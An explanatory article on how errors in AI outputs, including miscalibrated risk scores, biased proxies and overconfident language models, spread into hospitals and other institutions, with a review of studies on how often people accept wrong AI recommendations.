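# How errors in AI outputs spread into the institutions that rely on them

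## What does it mean for a model's errors to spread into an institution?

Many organisations now act on the outputs of AI models. Hospitals use models to pick out patients who may get worse, employers to sort job applications, and researchers to draft papers. A model here is a computer program that has learned patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. All such programs make mistakes. A mistake does little harm until somebody discharges a patient because of it or copies it into a file that other people will read. *Error transmission* happens when a mistake in a model's output passes into a human decision, a record or another system.

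A hypothetical hospital's emergency department uses a risk score that estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within a day. The hospital is the *consuming institution*, which means an organisation that uses a model's outputs to make decisions, keep records or write documents. The *model output* is whatever the model produces for people or other software to use. Here it is a percentage beside the patient's name, but it could also be a drafted discharge letter. The *reviewer*, in this case the doctor on duty, is the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect.

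Some of the score's mistakes have no pattern. A nurse might misread a thermometer and make one patient's score four points too high, while another slip makes someone else's too low. This is *random error*, and it largely cancels out across many patients. *Bias* is systematic error in one direction or against one group. For example, old people with serious infections often have no fever, so a score that relies heavily on fever will be consistently too low for patients over 80, and averaging across patients won't correct it.

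A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients who get a score of 20%, for example, about 20 in every 100 should develop sepsis. A model can rank sicker patients above healthier ones and still give them the wrong percentages. As *Perioperative risk scores* points out, the percentages may be wrong for everybody or only for particular subgroups. In the invented hospital, 15% of the patients over 80 who get a score of 5% develop sepsis.

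A risk percentage can lead to a false alarm or a miss only once the hospital picks a cut-off, say 10%, above which the software raises an alert. A *false positive* is an alert for a patient who doesn't have the condition, such as a man of 30 with flu who scores 14% and never develops sepsis. If a woman of 84 scores 5% and has sepsis by the next morning, the software has missed her, which is a *false negative*. Because the hospital chose the cut-off, it is partly responsible for the balance between false alarms and misses. With a cut-off of 4%, it would have caught her case but also sent many more healthy people for blood tests.

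### Five routes out of one wrong score

The error in the 84-year-old's score can travel in five ways.

1. The doctor on duty feels uneasy about her, sees the 5%, and sends her home.
2. The software copies "low sepsis risk" into her discharge letter. Her family doctor reads it that evening without knowing that a model produced it, because the letter lacks *provenance*, the record of where a statement came from.
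3. Junior doctors who see hundreds of low scores for old people without fever come to think of such patients as safe, and go on thinking so on wards that don't have the software. This is *bias inheritance*.
4. Patients with low scores get fewer blood tests, so the hospital records fewer of their infections, and the next version of the model learns from those records that old people rarely get sepsis. Such a cycle, in which a model's outputs change the data that people later use to judge, retrain or build models, is a *feedback loop*.
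5. Two hundred other hospitals have bought the same score and overlook the same kind of patient, so a transfer to the next town brings no fresh opinion. Reliance by many institutions on the same model, or on closely similar ones, is *algorithmic monoculture*.

Who could still stop the error depends on the route. The doctor on duty can, if she has a reason to doubt the 5% and the time to act. The family doctor would first have to find out that a model was involved. With the retrained model, no single patient's case looks odd, and only a comparison across thousands of patients would reveal the fault. An error can also move from one route to another, since a discharge letter written for one reader may end up as training data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points to a version that is harder to clean up, in which people whose judgement a model has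 already shaped produce data that everyone records as purely human.

Something close to the invented case has happened in real hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how hundreds of American hospitals deployed a commercial sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had little chance of noticing these error rates on the ward because they see alerts one patient at a time.

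### Automation bias

Research on people who accept wrong outputs began in aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, flight computers were taking over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults, and psychologists working with NASA wanted to know how this affected pilots' vigilance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. They used *automation bias* to mean the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut and stop actively looking for information. Later writers mostly use the term for the underlying tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it.

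The cockpit researchers distinguished two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as when the doctor starts antibiotics for the man with flu because of the alert, even though his blood tests are normal. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) matches these human errors with false positives and false negatives, which works for software that either raises an alert or shows nothing. The match is less clear when a score is always on display, because the same false negative can lead to either human error, depending on the design of the screen. A doctor who reads "5%, low risk" and discharges the patient has followed wrong advice, while a doctor who sees an empty alert box has had no warning.

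A doctor who makes a wrong decision while using a model might have made the same mistake unaided, so not every such decision counts as automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a stricter way of counting from earlier medical research, which includes only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautiously describes "early evidence" that reliance on AI tools can encourage automation bias. The caution applies to general-purpose AI, meaning models such as chatbots that handle many kinds of task. For older automation in aviation and monitoring, the report treats both omission and commission errors as established. It adds that evidence on generative tools has accumulated since January 2025, and that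 the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. Researchers still lack long-term studies and access to data on how people use these systems in practice. There is therefore little doubt that the effect exists, but how large it is in a given hospital or court is still mostly unknown.

### Neither misuse nor breakdown

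The 84-year-old's score arrives on time and in the usual format, the software runs as the hospital installed it, and everyone who relies on it means well, so nothing prompts anyone to look for a fault. Her case differs from deliberate misuse, such as using a chatbot to forge a medical certificate. It also differs from a system failure, such as a server crash that leaves the score column blank, because staff then know that they must manage without the score.

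Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and error transmission falls under the last two. They class invented facts and misleading advice as malfunctions, and automation bias as a systemic risk because it threatens people's ability to make their own informed choices.

A model can even predict accurately what it was built to predict and still do this kind of damage. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program for choosing patients who should get extra care. The program used past health spending as a stand-in for illness, and it was accurate by that standard. But less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the program picked too few Black patients for extra care. Nobody had tampered with it, and it had not crashed. The hospitals that switched on an untested sepsis model presumably meant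 well, but good intentions don't show that they took enough care.

In the older literature on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, "misuse" means relying on automation too much and doesn't imply malice. Researchers call the opposite failure, relying on it too little, "disuse". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both terms to a typology from 1997. Disuse also does harm, because when a doctor dismisses a correct alert, any good the model could have done is lost.

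### Compared with what?

A fair test of whether an institution should keep a model compares the institution with the model to the same institution without it, and counts all the errors on both sides. Cases in which the model misled somebody are not enough to justify dropping it, because hospitals also make plenty of mistakes without models. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 12 million American adults a year.

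In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka made a comparison of this kind with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and indicated which button to press. The others had only the gauges and a map. The aid was correct on 88 of 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students who had it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

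| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid reduced the total number of errors because it was right so often, but it also introduced errors that unaided students rarely made, or could not make because they had no wrong instructions to follow. Each event the aid got right added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each one it got wrong removed about 0.5. If the students' habits had stayed the same, an aid that failed on more than roughly one event in five would have left them worse off than no aid.

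Lyell and colleagues found a similar imbalance when 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Both experiments used students and planted far more faults than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, so the exact break-even point will not carry over to a real ward. But the overall effect there should still depend on how often the model is wrong.

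Outside the laboratory, the balance of benefit and harm can be clearly favourable. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, readings with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A model's accuracy on its own is a poor substitute for such a trial. In another study from the same review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. A hospital that bought the model because of the 92% would have seen little improvement in its physicians' performance. Sánchez also warns that trials are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm, so finding little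 evidence of harm is only weak reassurance.

Total error counts can hide who the errors affect. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno want researchers to ask "relative to what baseline, for whom" delegation to AI makes things better or worse, and "for whom" is the easier part to forget. Suppose the invented hospital used to miss 40 cases of sepsis a year, ten of them in patients over 80. With the score it misses 28, a drop of 30%, but 18 of those are in patients over 80, nearly twice as many as before.

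The baseline also becomes harder to observe over time. If doctors have lost practice at spotting sepsis themselves, switching the score off for a month does not show how the hospital performed before it had the score. Sánchez reports an early sign of such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors' extra mistakes would make the score look more useful than it is. The hospital would do better to count the cases it misses before it starts using the score.

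## What does a miscalibrated or biased output do to the decisions built on it?

Automation bias requires someone to trust a machine too much, but a wrong probability can do harm even when nobody does. Suppose a hospital's staff follow a protocol to start sepsis treatment for every patient whose AI-estimated risk is above 10%. If the estimates are too high, the staff will treat people who don't need it, and if they are too low, the staff will send home people who do. An inspector who checked whether the staff followed the protocol would find nothing wrong.

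### Measuring calibration

To check its score, the hospital needs the predictions for past patients and a record of who later developed sepsis. An analyst sorts the patients into bins by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share who developed sepsis. Plotting the observed share against the prediction gives a *calibration curve*. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the model overestimates risk.

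*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between prediction and outcome, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over all bins of (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

Analysts usually take ten bins of equal width. Three unequal ones are enough for an invented group of 10,000 patients.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
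|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 8,000 | 3% | 2% | 1 point | 0.8 |
| 10% to 20% | 1,000 | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 0.6 |
| Above 20% | 1,000 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| All | 10,000 | | | | 2.4 points |

Because the formula drops the sign of each gap, ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. ECE also changes with how the analyst draws the bins, which is why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). The Brier score needs no bins, but it also depends on how well the model separates events that occur from those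 that don't, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

More seriously for a hospital, ECE treats a six-point gap the same wherever it occurs. With a cut-off of 10%, only the middle row of the table produces wrong decisions. Patients in the top row stay below the cut-off whether their risk is 3% or 2%. The bottom row contributes most to ECE, but its patients stay above the cut-off whether their risk is 40% or 30%. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes the same point about treatment decisions in general, that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the treatment threshold.

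### From a probability to an action

The right cut-off depends on the cost of a false alarm, C_FP, and the cost of a missed case, C_FN. Let p be the patient's true risk, and assume that treatment fully prevents the loss from the disease.

- If the doctor treats, the only possible cost is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If the doctor doesn't treat, the only possible cost is a missed case, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

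Treating is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

The 1,000 patients in the middle row have a predicted risk of 12%, so the staff treat them all. Their true risk is 6%, so 60 would have developed sepsis and 940 would not. Treating everyone results in a loss of 940 units, while treating no one would have resulted in a loss of 60 × 9 = 540. The miscalibration therefore added 400 units of loss, although the staff followed a rule that would have been the best available if the percentages had been right.

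Scores that are too low have the opposite effect, leading staff to treat too few patients. Among the hospital's patients over 80 with a score of 5%, 15% develop sepsis. The staff treat none of these patients, so for every 1,000 of them, the 150 missed cases cost 1,350 units. Treating all 1,000 would have cost 850.

If treatment prevents only half of the loss, the threshold rises to about 18%. A hospital that kept the 10% rule would then treat too many people, even with a perfect model.

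Medical statisticians call this calculation *net benefit*. It is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the threshold. At a 10% threshold the multiplier is one ninth, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that acting on a model beats treating nobody only if the observed rate of disease among the flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody only if the rate among the unflagged patients is below it. Treating the 1,000 patients with a true risk of 6% is therefore worse than treating nobody, because 6% is below the 10% threshold. Hoessly adds that the calculation becomes arbitrary if nobody has based the threshold on real harms and benefits.

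In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point to a miscalibrated model that does better than both crude policies but would do much better still after recalibration, which means adjusting its percentages to fit observed frequencies. Recalibration is usually far easier than building a model that ranks patients better.

### Why AUROC does not reveal the problem

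Developers often summarize a model's accuracy with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. A model that gave every patient exactly twice their true risk would rank patients as well as any model could, and halving its scores would leave its AUROC unchanged. But if the hospital treated everyone who scored above 10%, it would needlessly treat patients whose true risk was between 5% and 10%. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the hospital's average rate is right on average but useless for choosing between patients. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) advise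 clinicians to ask about ranking, calibration and net benefit before they trust a tool, and note that evaluations often neglect calibration.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The untested sepsis model that Sánchez describes came from Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital software, which had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own hospital's records and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts on 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total).

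The model does slightly better on Hoessly's two tests than these figures suggest. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, against about 5% of those without. For a hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting on the alerts would be a little better than treating nobody or treating everybody. But doctors in Michigan were already treating some patients. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and the model raised about 6,100 false alarms in finding them. Even if all 183 alerts had led to prompt treatment, the alerts would have done more good than harm only if a miss was more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

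In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to the outcome Epic chose to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The two sides disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but Singh doesn't accuse Epic of a faulty analysis.

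*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with 922,754 patients and reports 0.65, so the Michigan result was not an outlier. Results differed very widely between hospitals.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. False alarms were still common, since at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To reach 60%, one health system had to set its cut-off at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could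 have far more misses or false alarms than it planned for. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### A calibrated score for the wrong outcome

Epic had used clinicians' actions as a stand-in for illness. The program Sánchez describes for allocating extra care used money as the stand-in. It shows that a model can pass a calibration test for every group and still produce biased decisions.

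*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores a program gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race as an input. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

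The score was a fair forecast of costs but not a fair measure of illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they found it harder to get care or trusted it less.

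The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This swap raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The doctors who made the final choice could have corrected this but barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the scheme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

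The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same kind of input data and the same training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A hospital that had tested the original program only against costs would have had no reason to ask for the change.

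### When the confidence is in the wording

A sepsis score is a number that somebody can check. *Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, answer in sentences, and readers have to guess from the tone how far to trust them. The models do compute something like a score, because they produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, but users usually don't see it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these internal probabilities with the judgments of 301 people in the United States. The participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Here too the measure was the AUROC, this time showing how often a correct answer got more confidence than a wrong one. The models' internal probabilities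 scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, not much better than guessing.

On multiple-choice questions, the participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The study's design may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half right, and a person used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect a higher score. The design is less likely to explain why people could hardly tell good answers from bad ones.

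In a second set of experiments, participants trusted long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones of 34 words, and short ones more than an answer given with only the model's confidence level. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, and matching the wording to the model's internal probability narrowed both gaps, but it did not make the participants' own answers more accurate.

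A hedge also means different things to different readers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to assign probability ranges to phrases a model had written. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident phrases as more confident than other speakers did, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident phrases. The exact differences are uncertain because each language had ten or fewer annotators, but an institution that works in several languages can't assume that a translated "probably" conveys the same degree of confidence.

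One possible way round the problem is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage, but newer models vary widely in how accurately they estimate this. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists have long found people to be. In one test, the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year. They estimated a 34.2% chance of being right but were right 9.6% of the time.

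Among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's. Five models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar spread among models filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13, while several older models were above 0.4. Good calibration is therefore possible, but a buyer can't infer it from a model's release date or accuracy.

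Part of the trouble seems to come from *instruction tuning*, the step that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after tuning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the identical answer came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues find that tuning also makes the confidence that models state in words less reliable, while Terranova and colleagues find that it helps. The methods differ, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

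An overconfident percentage leads to bad decisions just as an inflated risk score does. Suppose checking one of a model's answers costs an office $1 and an uncaught mistake costs $6. At the 88% confidence that Michael and colleagues recorded, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.12 × $6 = $0.72, so the office skips it. At the true accuracy of 79%, the expected loss is $1.26, so the office should have checked.

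Recalibration would correct that decision, but the office still would not know which answers are wrong. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with well-calibrated confidence gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing that to 5% by withholding the lowest-confidence answers would also remove more than half of the correct ones.

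## How often do people accept a wrong AI recommendation?

An office that can't tell which of a model's answers are wrong usually asks a person to check them. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers knowingly show people wrong advice and count how often they accept it. In the main experiments that report a count, people accepted between about a fifth and two-thirds of the wrong suggestions. Much of this variation comes from how hard the mistakes were to see.

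Researchers count acceptance in different ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in radiology, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This is a looser rule than counting only people who switched away from a correct answer. Other experiments report only a drop in accuracy, which also includes people who were confused by the advice and gave a different wrong answer. Several of the best-known experiments also lack a comparison group without advice, so they can't show how many errors the advice caused.

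### Cockpit experiments

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a flight experiment that compared students who had a computer aid with students who did not. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They also missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3%.

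On average, the students with the aid believed that it announced events 81% of the time, but they still followed it. The true figure was 94%. Skitka found large differences between individuals. One student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, but they said this after the flight, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. In a second experiment, with 144 students, having two people in the crew instead of one reduced neither kind of error.

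Professional pilots did no better in a simulated flight. Researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system announced a fire that didn't exist, as the researchers had programmed it to do. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

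A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, published in a medical informatics journal, covered how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. Shortcogs, a catalogue of cognitive biases, lists the review as a basic reference on the subject. By 2012, researchers had shifted their attention from cockpits to hospitals, where the most striking figures now come from radiology.

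### Radiologists reading scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the size of each group.

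| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the top row combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because nobody in the experiment read mammograms without advice. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have been correct 65% of the time, for example, right advice added about 15 points and wrong advice took away about 45. Experience reduced the gap but did not close it. The inexperienced readers were also more easily swayed than the others towards a category that was too high, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

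*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 ratings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 ratings without AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. With 30 ratings per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the experts, but the effect on beginners is too large to put down to chance.

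An AI can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was normal.

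A study of everyday practice found a lower rate. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have long printed a suggested diagnosis on the tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infections, cites the study, which examined tracings that the machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

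### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

A chatbot gives an argument for its diagnosis, which could make a mistake either easier to spot or more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

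Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and all the physicians could also consult ordinary medical references. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the answers for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

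Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

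The course clearly did not make these physicians immune to wrong AI recommendations. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison. The newest models make fewer diagnostic errors than ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers wrote the errors used in this trial, so the result depends less on the model's age than most findings about chatbots do. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a countermeasure on 72 physicians.

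### Checking figures and school marks

Much of the checking that institutions ask for is more routine than diagnosis. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and participants decided whether it was correct. The researchers used the first three tables to create a good or bad first impression and scored only the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

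People accepted some kinds of error far more often than others. They accepted 18% of figures with a wrong digit, which they could catch by comparing two numbers, and about 23% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They accepted 69% of figures that were in the table but broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Catching those errors required understanding the task, and people missed them even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

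Beck and colleagues found no sign that a wrong figure made people slow down. People spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one. Tracking review times would not have helped an office identify which errors its reviewers had missed.

The radiology experiments and the emissions study can't show whether people defer to AI in particular or to any advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by varying only the stated source of the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. In the harsh version four were right, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version one was right,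 so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | about 1.9 points | about 1.8 points |

When teachers were shown a harsh mark, their own marks were 0.20 points further from the fair mark if the harsh mark was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark under the colleague label. When the mark shown was lenient, the label made no clear difference.

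The table shows a larger effect than the 22% that has attracted attention, and it has little to do with AI. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one, even with the checklist in front of them. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People seem to rely on advice in general, and labelling it as AI sometimes makes them rely on it a little more.

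It is less clear why harshness matters. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, suggests that people assume a strict AI is competent, which is plausible but unproven. In support, Goulas and colleagues report that teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically account for much of the effect. But the teachers gave those ratings after marking the exercise, and even in the harsh version they rated the AI, on average, as less able than the human colleague.

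### From planted errors to ordinary error rates

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the main set, and Goulas and colleagues gave every teacher a wrong mark. A hospital with a more accurate tool has to adjust these results for that tool's lower error rate before applying them.

Suppose that the 14-point loss in the physicians' trial came entirely from the three cases with planted errors. The loss per wrong recommendation is then 14.0 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points. If the loss grows in proportion to *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

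average loss = 28 × e

At an error rate of 5%, the average score drops by 1.4 points. The same conversion for the first-choice diagnosis gives 18.3 ÷ 0.5 = 36.6 points per wrong recommendation. In 10,000 cases with 500 wrong recommendations, physicians would make about 183 more wrong first diagnoses than with a tool that was always right.

No hospital can buy a tool that is right every time, so the more useful comparison is with having no tool. Let *b* be the number of points that a correct recommendation adds to the score of an unaided physician. Because the 28 points are the distance between right and wrong advice, a wrong recommendation leaves the physician 28 − b points worse off than without any. The average change compared with no tool is

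b × (1 − e) − (28 − b) × e = b − 28e

The tool helps if correct advice adds more than 1.4 points when 5% of the recommendations are wrong, or more than 14 points when half are wrong, as in the trial. The trial can't show whether the tool would help in a real hospital, because every physician who took part could consult ChatGPT.

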